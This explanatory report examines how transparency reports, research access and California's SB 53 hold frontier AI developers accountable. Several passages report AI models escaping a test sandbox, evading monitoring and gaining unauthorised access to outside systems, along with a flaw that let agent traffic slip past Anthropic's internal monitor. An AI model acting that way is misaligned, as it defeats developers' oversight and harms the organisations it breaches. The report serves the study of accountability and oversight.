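# Transparency reports and academic access to compute as tools for accountability in frontier AI

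## How disclosure and research access are supposed to hold AI developers to account

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are foundation models, which learn from broad data and which people can adapt to many tasks. Where the frontier begins is partly a matter of choice. California law sets the line at training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any general-purpose model that performs no more than a year behind the best. "Compute" is the computing power used to train, run or study models. Researchers measure it in FLOP (floating-point arithmetic operations) or in hours of use of GPUs, the chips on which most models run.

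AI developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does, and two remedies come up often in policy debates. One is for governments to make developers publish transparency reports, which give specified information about a model or the company's practices, either yearly or at each release. The most familiar kind is the system card, which accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and limit severe risks. The other remedy is to give independent researchers the compute and model access they need to check what developers publish. Both remedies support external scrutiny, in which people the developer does not control test, check or criticize its models and claims.

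### What developers know and outsiders do not

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) notes that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how the dataset was constructed. Leaving out such details about how a model was made makes the model harder to check. For example, a model can do well on a safety test from memory if the questions are in its training data, and only someone who can search that data will know.

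A developer also knows every test it ran, which version of the model it tested, and which tests went badly, while the public sees only a selection. Brundage and colleagues (2026) observe that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

Developers also use their strongest models for their own research and operations, sometimes before any release, and outsiders can't learn about that use by testing the public product. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), evaded monitoring and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that during cybersecurity tests its own models had reached the internet through misconfigured environments and gained unauthorised access to three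 organisations' systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts both cases and notes that Anthropic at first failed to detect incidents in its own testing.

Developers do not always have the missing information themselves. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023) therefore says external scrutiny should both verify what developers claim and uncover what they have missed or had reason not to look for.

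Some of the secrecy is justified. Details of a safety filter help people who want to get round it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can let a skilled outsider work out part of its architecture. Privileged access is needed because developers cannot safely publish everything.

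### Levels of access

What a checker can find out depends on what the developer lets them see and touch.

| Level | What the checker gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing more | Asking a dangerous question in a hundred wordings and counting the refusals |
| Grey-box | A partial view of the workings, such as the probabilities of possible answers | Seeing that the model came close to giving an answer it refused to give |
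| White-box | The model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its architecture and its full internal activity | Looking inside the model for signs that it recognises a test as a test |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, logs, source code, internal documents, versions without safeguards | Searching the training data for the test questions |
| Embedded evaluator | Works inside the company with access similar to an employee's | Watching whether staff follow up an alarm about one of the company's own AI agents |

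The first four labels come from Brundage and colleagues (2026). White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access, while outside-the-box access is separate from all three. The boundaries are not settled, since Brundage and colleagues class fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples) as outside-the-box access, while Charnock and colleagues, in the paper on dangerous capabilities, class it as white-box. "Deeper access" is a convenient name for everything beyond black-box access.

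That second paper also distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time, which are often all called "access". Time can be the scarcest of the three. For example, Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

As of January 2026, most outside evaluators worked with black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Embedded evaluation is newer. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found, among other flaws, that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agent traffic, so monitoring would probably miss much of it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific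 knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues in the paper on embedded assessments.

### The accountability chain

Transparency reports and research access are meant to make AI developers accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because it need not involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

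Scholars disagree about the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a consequence, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequence can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum can impose it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI, agrees with Bovens on sanctions, and adds a final stage in which the developer updates the system. The stricter reading seems more useful for AI companies, because a company that can stop answering when the questions become awkward has little obligation to answer.

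Disclosure and research access are supposed to hold frontier AI developers to account through a chain of four steps. The developer releases information, someone able to check it does so, the result becomes known, and the developer faces a consequence. A hypothetical claim shows how each step can fail. Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can help with task X, a difficult stage in making a biological weapon, and concludes that "our model cannot help with task X".

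If a company publishes nothing about an issue, or says only that it "considered" the issue, outsiders have nothing to test. Verification has little value when a company makes only trivial claims.

If a developer publishes a claim that its model cannot do X, but outsiders have only the public chat window, they will ask about X and the model will refuse. That refusal is equally consistent with the model being unable to do X and with it being able to but trained to decline. To tell which is true, outsiders need a version without the refusals, or permission to fine-tune them away, plus enough compute and time for many attempts. Without these, the test will probably give a false negative, missing a danger that exists.

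Researchers may get access to a model under a contract that gives the developer the final say on publication. If they then coax the model into helping with a task it is meant to refuse, the developer can withhold that finding from customers and regulators, who will continue to rely on the system card. Anderljung and colleagues write that a developer that can stop scrutinisers from informing the relevant people can prevent their findings from being useful.

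Even after a research team publishes its findings and newspapers report them, a disputed claim can remain unchanged in a developer's system card if customers stay, no regulator has the power to act and the company's board does nothing. *AI auditing* (2024), a study of audit practice, reports that, unlike audits in more mature industries, AI audits do not consistently lead to recalls, redesigns or changes in policy.

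The chain can also work without every step taking place because, as Bovens notes, many actors foresee a bad verdict and adjust beforehand. In *Targeting Transparency*, a review of disclosure policies, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) report that some chemical companies required to disclose their toxic pollution cut it before the public or the press had responded.

### Reports without checkers, checkers without information

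The tobacco industry shows what happens when nobody outside a company can check its statements against its files. Tobacco companies had data on the harm their products did, and for about fifty years they concealed it and made fraudulent claims of safety.

Compulsory disclosure works better in some settings than in others. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) compares two American cases. Since 1997 restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners moved towards restaurants with better grades, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. State rules on disclosing medical errors in hospitals were ineffective, because telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome took expert judgement, most patients ignored the hospital report cards, and few people were present when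 mistakes happened.

A system card looks more like the hospital case than the restaurant grade, because the measures are disputed, reading them takes expertise, and much of the relevant conduct has few witnesses. The restaurant grade also comes from a government inspector who examines the kitchen using a 100-point checklist, whereas developers write their own system cards.

Evaluators also struggle when they lack information. According to Brundage and colleagues (2026), those who depend on a developer's ordinary interface run into very low query limits, faults that show up only after hours of testing, and updates mid-evaluation that invalidate earlier results. Evaluators can face obstacles even when they work on site. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved, and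 there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Auditors can have information about a company and still fail to hold it to account. Enron's auditors missed or did not report its fraud, and Enron was paying their firm about $27 million for consulting on top of $25 million for auditing. With such failures in mind, Anderljung and colleagues set six requirements for external scrutiny, under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. The searching attitude, the least obvious of these, means looking beyond a fixed checklist. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, and AI developers could game a fixed checklist in the same way.

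Who supplies the compute affects how independent an evaluator can be. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They must also be able to repeat their tests and sustain their work over time. The paper treats computing credits that a provider can withdraw as only partial control. In its twelve African evaluation projects, a small sample drawn from public documents, teams that designed the tests without controlling the compute, funding or model access behind them reached partial independence at most.

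### Verifiable claims and their limits

Whether anyone can check a claim depends on how it is worded. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by a large group from OpenAI, universities and non-profit institutes, defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on whose likelihood people can bring evidence and arguments to bear. "Our model cannot help with task X" barely qualifies, because it doesn't specify the version of the model, the users or the point of comparison. A better claim might be "With its refusals removed, this model made novices no more successful at X than a search engine did, in a trial whose protocol we publish." Someone with access to that version of the model could repeat the trial and get a different result.

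The paper recommends ten mechanisms to support verifiable claims, including third-party auditing, incident sharing and government funding of compute for academics. It also gives three reasons why such claims are not enough.

Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but the general ones usually matter more to society. The trial with novices can be checked, but a model could pass it and still help an expert with X, or a novice with something else. Verifiable claims may also go unchecked. Consumers and policymakers may never ask for verification, and the 2020 paper adds that the burden should not fall on them. Even when someone shows a claim to be false, the problem may go uncorrected because the people harmed often lack the political power to insist. The paper concludes that regulation will be necessary.

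Six years later, Brundage and colleagues (2026) found that companies' claims about how well their safeguards work were still often vague. They also found that outsiders mostly measured models, partly because developers had made too few claims specific enough to verify.

### What would count as better scrutiny

Fung and colleagues distinguish disclosure that has effects, because somebody visibly changes behaviour, from disclosure that is effective, because the change significantly advances the policy's purpose. Pollution reporting reduced overall releases of listed chemicals, but some manufacturers may have switched to unlisted and more toxic ones, and others only changed how they estimated their releases. Similarly, if a system card doubles in length after a new rule, the rule has had an effect, but the extra length is not enough to make it effective.

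Better evidence would be outsiders finding errors that the developer missed or left out, developers correcting their claims, or developers changing what they do, for instance by repairing a monitoring system or delaying a release. Even these signs are hard to interpret, because a rise in reported errors may mean better checkers or worse models, and a fall may mean that developers have become more careful because outsiders are checking.

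Researchers have used several methods to study whether disclosure and research access hold AI developers to account, and each covers a different part of the process. Some score companies on what they disclose, which measures the release of information but gives little evidence of whether anyone used it. Others survey researchers about whether they have the compute and access they need, though people who want more of a resource may overstate how scarce it is. The records of access programmes show who received what, and sometimes what they published with it. Case studies can follow a single claim from publication to consequence, but published cases tend to be those in which somebody found something. Before-and-after comparisons come closest to measuring effectiveness, but models, laws and public attention all change over the same months, so a developer's improved conduct may have another cause.

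## What an AI transparency report contains

"Transparency report" is a loose name for at least four kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | How often | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide report | The company | Yearly | Nobody outside, unless the company hires someone |
| Report for an outside index | The company, or the index's researchers if it declines | Once per edition | The researchers judge whether each answer is specific enough, without inspecting company records |
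| Submission to the OECD framework | The company | Once per reporting period | The OECD publishes the answers and does not audit them |
| System card | The developer, sometimes with material from outside evaluators | At each major release | Outside evaluators may test the model, but the developer usually controls the text |

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* and Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* are examples of company-wide reports. They describe policies, staff and review procedures across many products, so readers learn little about any one model. The agreements under which OpenAI restructured in October 2025 require its for-profit arm to publish a different kind of yearly report, on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, noted in September 2026 that the first was due soon.

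The main outside index is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues began in 2023. Each report answers 100 set questions about a company's flagship model. For the December 2025 edition, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports. The team at Stanford CRFM, the university centre that runs the index, wrote reports on six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The team could use only what those six had already made public, whereas a company writing its own report can reveal something new. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7 of the 23 companies contacted agreed to write their own report, down from 14 of 19 the year before.

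The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. Companies answer open-ended questions in prose, and one of the first is how a company classifies risks. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it by describing OpenAI's own safety framework. Other companies can describe their frameworks in different terms, which makes the answers hard to compare. The OECD is now piloting a second version of the reporting framework.

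System cards contain the most detail about a model's behaviour. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will comply with the company's harassment policy before any other safeguards act, so about one output in 2,100 would break it. The estimate is based on users' conversations with an earlier model, and outsiders cannot see those conversations. Readers also cannot work out how many outputs will break the policy, because that depends on how much people use the model, and no company gave the 2025 index detailed usage figures.

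Some cards include findings from outside evaluators, but the developer sets the terms. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published AI companies' answers to its survey in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). OpenAI answered that it has the final say on what its system cards include from evaluators' reports. Evaluators may publish tests they run independently on the released model, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish results from testing before release.

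### A fixed format, borrowed from social media

The company itself sets the questions it answers in all of these documents except the index reports and the OECD submissions. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard report that every developer would publish periodically, modeled on social media companies' transparency reports.

Google started transparency reporting among internet companies in 2010, when it published how often governments had asked it to remove content or hand over information. Six companies published such reports in 2012, and more than 60 did in 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance had made users suspicious. Campaign groups ranked the companies, and Twitter reorganised its report to follow a template from outside researchers. But publication was voluntary, and new voluntary reporting from the major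 platforms fell steeply after 2021. By early 2024, X (formerly Twitter) had stopped updating its transparency page.

The European Union then made reporting compulsory for large platforms and specified much of what they had to report. Compulsory reporting can reveal information that a company is unlikely to volunteer. X's first report under the new law, for example, showed that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for Dutch, Polish, Hebrew and several other languages.

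Bommasani and colleagues drew six design principles from this history. Three describe what the better social media reports already did:

- **Centralisation:** the information is all in one place.
- **Structure:** set headings tell readers what they will find.
- **Contextualisation:** the report explains enough for people with different expertise to interpret it.

The other three describe what most of those reports lacked:

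- **Independent specification:** someone other than the company decides what the report must cover.
- **Standardisation:** every company answers the same questions in the same form.
- **Methodology:** the company explains how it worked out each statistic.

The last principle matters a great deal for AI because small choices in testing can change a result. Google compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used test for language models. It gave Gemini 32 worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step, while GPT-4's score came from five examples and ordinary prompting. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought both models had been tested the same way.

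A fixed format also makes gaps visible. Under the proposal a company can decline to answer, but it should leave the question in the report and, if possible, say why. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 when it gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details.

Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a standard because it might lead a young industry to adopt transparency reports early, whereas social media companies did so only after public scandals. They added that companies could give several governments the same answers, which would cut the cost of compliance. This second benefit was modest at the time, since the six government policies they examined in early 2024 together covered only 43 of their 100 questions.

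The proposal does less to ensure that the answers are true. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that social media companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to validate their reports, and a company can put false or flattering numbers in a standard form as easily as in any other document.

### The 100 indicators

The proposal took its questions from the index, whose team rewrote most of them for 2025. Of the 100 current indicators, 55 are new, 36 adapt older ones and 9 are unchanged. Each consists of a question, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer. Some are stricter than before. In earlier editions a company could earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but it must now list the abilities it specifically optimised for in the last stages of training.

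| Domain | Topics and number of indicators | Sample questions |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34): what went into the model | Data acquisition 12, data processing 3, data properties 5, compute 9, methods 3, other resources 2 | "Is the compute provider disclosed?" "What is the cost of building the model?" |
| Model (30): what it is and how the company tested and released it | Model information 4, access 4, capabilities 4, risks 5, mitigations 5, release 8 | "Are the model's weights openly released?" "Are risk thresholds disclosed?" |
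| Downstream (36): who uses it, for what, and under what rules | Usage data 5, impact 7, monitoring after release 7, behaviour policy 4, downstream mitigations 5, acceptable use 5, accountability 3 | "What are the 5 largest government contracts for use of the model?" "Does the developer disclose a whistleblower protection policy?" |

The first upstream question is how the company acquired its training data, and the notes list possible methods, such as crawling the web or licensing data. IBM named the four methods it uses and received the point. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI received no point for a sentence from its system card that mentions public information from the internet, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. The list begins with "including", so there may be other sources, and the sentence doesn't specify whether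 OpenAI crawled the web itself or used existing datasets.

A company can earn a good number of points without revealing much. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the fullest of the 2025 set, IBM earns three points for questions about the people who write training data by stating that it acquired no new human-written data. It earns the point for government contracts by explaining that it cannot share customer details without the customers' consent. The index's team deliberately accepts such answers because knowing that a company lacks some information, or has signed a contract against sharing it, is better than knowing nothing. A full mark on a question may therefore mean only that the company explained why it did not provide the information.

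Other answers contain specific commitments that outsiders can hold a company to. In its answer on risk thresholds, IBM states that it will hold back any model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, its own test of harmful behaviour. People can object that the threshold is too low or the test too easy, and they can run the test themselves because the prompts are public.

### Questions that matter to outside researchers

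Several indicators cover whether independent researchers can get at a model, and on what terms.

**Researcher credits** let people use a model free or at a discount through its API, the interface other programs use to send it queries. A company earns the point by stating where to apply, who qualifies and how soon applicants will get a decision, or by stating that it offers no credits. IBM offers credits to academics in its joint laboratory with MIT and to businesses it invites, and has no application process for anyone else.

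**Specialised access** covers early, subsidised or deeper access, and the company must count the recipients by sector. IBM reported subsidised access for 66 academics and early access to the weights for seven commercial partners. These counts are more useful than a programme description because they show who received access.

A **safe harbour** is a promise not to take legal action against people who test a model in good faith. According to the index's notes, the promise should cover flaws in the AI as well as in software security, and should depend on the researcher's behaviour rather than on the company's discretion. Here too a company can earn the point by saying it has no such policy. IBM earned it by citing a policy written for research on security flaws.

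A point on any of the three questions means that researchers know what to expect from the company, but not that it will help them. The number of points is therefore a poor measure of access.

The indicators on **reproducible evaluations** are harder to satisfy with wording alone, because a company must publish the code and prompts for its tests of capabilities, risks, and how well its mitigations work. IBM's published prompts are especially useful because its model weights are public, so anyone with enough compute can repeat the risk test on the same model. With a closed model, researchers who have the prompts still depend on the developer to keep the tested version available. No company met the standard for mitigations. An outsider would normally need the model both with and without its safeguards to repeat a mitigation test.

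**Train-test overlap** is the share of a test's questions that also appear in the training data. The sample answer gives a figure for each test, such as 1.6% for one coding exam and 4% for an information-retrieval test. No company provided these figures in 2025, and IBM said it had not measured the overlap for the models in question. Outsiders who cannot search the training data cannot measure it themselves.

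Another question, on evaluations before release, requires the company to name the outside evaluators, describe any payments and say who controls the results. IBM disclosed that it pays two security firms to attack its models. It also disclosed that it can withhold results from the public leaderboards that test its models early. A reader who knows this will give less weight to a good leaderboard score that IBM does publish.

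### A worked example: training compute

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron, and someone asks how much compute went into training it. A vague answer would be, "We trained Heron on a large cluster of modern AI chips, using compute comparable to that of other leading models." Nobody can check this answer because it contains no quantity, and it would be equally true if the training run had been several times larger.

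An adequate answer would be: "Heron's final training run took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which we estimated from 4.2 million hours of use on H100 chips. The run used 4,000 chips for 44 days. Heron has 100 billion parameters, and we trained it on 10 trillion tokens." Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it reads.

A reader can test this answer in three ways. The first uses a rule of thumb that training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter per token:

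compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24

This agrees with the stated total. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the reader would count only those.) Running 4,000 chips for 44 days of 24 hours gives 4.2 million chip-hours, which also matches the report. Dividing the total by the chip-hours gives about 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. An H100 can do about 10^15 in the number format usually used for training, so the chips ran at about 40% of their top speed, which is normal. A result above 100% would have meant that the report contained a mistake or a lie.

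The reader also learns that Heron used about a seventeenth of the compute at which California's law draws the line for frontier developers.

The same arithmetic can be applied to a real answer, where it reveals a discrepancy. IBM states that training Granite 3.0 8B took 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP. With 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives 5.8 × 10^23, which is close. But IBM also reports 768 chips, 120 days and 832,102 chip-hours, while 768 chips running continuously for 120 days would provide 2.2 million chip-hours. Perhaps the run had long pauses, or used fewer chips for part of the time, or one of the figures is wrong. IBM earned the point for each of these answers, which shows that the index can award points for figures that don't appear to match. Still, because IBM gave specific figures, an outsider can see the discrepancy and ask about it, which the vague answer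 about Heron didn't allow.

Even one disclosed number helps readers estimate how much compute a model took to train. In its card for the gpt-oss models, whose weights are public, OpenAI states that the larger one took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. At Heron's speed, that would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. But OpenAI earned no points on compute for o3, its flagship in the 2025 index.

These checks can reveal inconsistent answers, but a company could pass them by inventing figures that agree. Someone would have to see the logs or the electricity bills to tell whether the figures are true. The compute figure for a final run also leaves out earlier experiments. IBM put the compute for developing its whole Granite 3.0 family at 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about nine times that of the 8B model's final run.

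### Models at work inside the company

The index covers one flagship model per company, but models in internal use can also cause harm, as the escape from OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 showed. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California and the EU already have rules on internal use, but these do not specify what information companies should make public.

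Their proposal covers any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core systems. It applies even if the public can use the same model. Earlier definitions covered only models that a company keeps to itself, which would leave out a public model that also writes the code for training its successor. Charnock and colleagues sort the disclosures into four categories:

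- **Capabilities:** how the internal model relates to the public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research and software engineering, and what share of the company's internal computing it accounts for.
- **Usage:** which tasks it does, whether it typically runs without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
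- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to get the model to fool those monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and what it plans to do if the model behaves in a worrying way.

The usage questions seem the most valuable. Outsiders could track, from one report to the next, the proportion of changes that a human reviews, and an embedded evaluator could compare that figure with the company's records. Several governance questions are more like those in the OECD framework, and a company could answer them by restating its policies.

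### How a company divides its compute

How a company uses its chips partly shows its priorities, whatever it says about them. The 2025 index already includes a question on how a company divides compute among its teams. IBM reported using 37% to decide on the mix of training data, 17% to tune training settings, 16% for each of the two main stages of training, and 14% for miscellaneous work. The index's sample answer lists safety separately, at 15%, but IBM's categories don't show how much went to safety.

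Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much stricter version, published in November 2026. They want to make it possible to verify that a company has slowed its work on more capable AI, which would matter if companies or governments agreed on a slowdown. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as who started it, on which type of chip, and for how long.
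2. It converts the hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of a random sample of projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the account.

In one example of a company that has not slowed down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, another 2% to serving customers in ways that also produce training data, 4% to classifiers that detect misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. In an example of a company that has slowed down, 20% goes to capabilities research and 51% to serving customers.

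The hard part is deciding which research advances capabilities. Dean and Larsen count any research that improves them, including safety work that also makes models more capable, but admit they can't define this crisply. A company under pressure to show a low figure would have a strong incentive to reclassify projects or do some of the work on computers the log doesn't cover. Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, but estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. They also recommend publishing the figures where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety framework that California requires and later in financial disclosures.

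### The case against fuller disclosure

Google gave the index one of the more detailed arguments for withholding information. It declined to disclose its training compute because competitors could combine the figure with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data to work out its approach. It also argued that attackers might use the same details to reverse-engineer the model and find weaknesses.

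The arithmetic for Heron supports part of this. Anyone who knows the compute and the number of tokens can divide one by the other to estimate the model's size. Competitors can use the same relationships that help readers catch mistakes to infer what a developer left out, so a developer must give up some secrecy to make its answers checkable. The loss may be fairly small, though, because the index requires only one significant figure, and the research group Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the compute behind many closed models. IBM's extensive disclosure is weaker evidence that the loss is small. IBM publishes its weights anyway, and the model in its compute answers used far less compute than frontier models, so it had less to protect than Google does.

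On security, Wan and colleagues reply that companies can describe how they guard their model weights, at the level of detail the index requires, with little or no loss of protection. Eight of the 13 companies did so, including Google and Anthropic, which cite security when they decline to answer other questions. This is a good answer to the worry about describing safeguards, but it does not address Google's worry about compute and architecture, or its separate concern that details of its training data would help people plant harmful material in that data.

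Companies also have legal reasons to withhold information. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and that reporting a risk may make it easier for injured customers to sue. This helps explain the secrecy, but it is a weak reason for the public to accept it, since the information would serve people who might have a claim, among others.

Transparency reports also cost money. Social media companies had to build internal systems to produce their statistics, and some critics wondered whether the money would have been better spent on moderation. The index gave companies four weeks to answer its 100 questions, with up to two more on request, and one company declined because its team was too busy. For a developer the size of Google or OpenAI, writing up what it already knows should be a minor expense. Answers that require new measurements cost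 more. For instance, to estimate how often users break its rules, a company would have to review a random sample of conversations, because a count of detected violations leaves out the ones it missed. Another company replied that this kind of transparency does not suit businesses that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to other businesses.

Charnock and colleagues answer most objections to disclosing information about internal models by varying who sees it and when. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details under confidentiality agreements. A company could wait until after release to publish facts about a new model family, and could give compute as proportions rather than totals. To limit the burden of testing, it could report benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days,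 whichever came first.

This protects trade secrets, but the public has to rely on a regulator or evaluator to read the confidential part properly and act on it. Charnock and colleagues accept that a regulator might still dislike what it found, but argue that developers are better off discovering such problems early. That may not persuade a company that expects a penalty. They also warn that if a company publicly revealed a large shift of compute towards internal research, its rivals might speed up their own. This concern applies to Dean and Larsen's plan, which would publish this information every two weeks. The figures could reassure rivals during an agreed slowdown that nobody was cheating, but without an agreement they might show each company how far it had fallen behind.

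## What the law requires frontier developers to publish or file

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so what American frontier developers must disclose depends mainly on state and European Union law. California acted first among the states with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to publish several documents that they had been publishing by choice, and it provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

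### Who SB 53 covers

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it would exceed the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.

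Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a rough measure of danger, because a well-funded start-up with nothing yet on sale could train a model as capable as OpenAI's and have to publish only a few basic facts about it. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise legislators every year on whether these definitions need updating.

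Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

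SB 53 does not require companies to report on many of the harms now in dispute, because they fall outside that definition. For example, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and gives dangerous medical advice.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

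| When | Who must act | What they disclose | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | A transparency report with basic facts | The public |
| At each release | Large developers | Summaries, in the same report, of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public |
| All year round, with a yearly review | Large developers | The safety framework, and any material change within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
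| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Large developers | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | An incident report | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Within 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A warning | The police or another suitable authority |

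The basic facts are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most product announcements already contain them.

A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. A system card containing all this satisfies the law. But the company chooses its own tests, and it can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

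The safety framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. The company decides what to promise, but it must comply with the framework once it has published it.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model to a third party, so a model that only the developer uses can go without one indefinitely. The developer must still send its summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, and within the office only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The law allows officials to share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies,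 but does not give them the same permission for the summaries.

Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, and they can be very short. The state's form must include fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Starting in 2027, the office must publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

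### Redactions, false statements and fines

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not assign any agency to review the redactions, so readers have to trust the developer's explanation unless the Attorney General investigates.

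The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Research by outsiders could therefore have a legal use. For example, if a company states in its system card that its model cannot help make a biological weapon, and independent researchers then show that it can, the Attorney General could ask what the company knew when it published the card.

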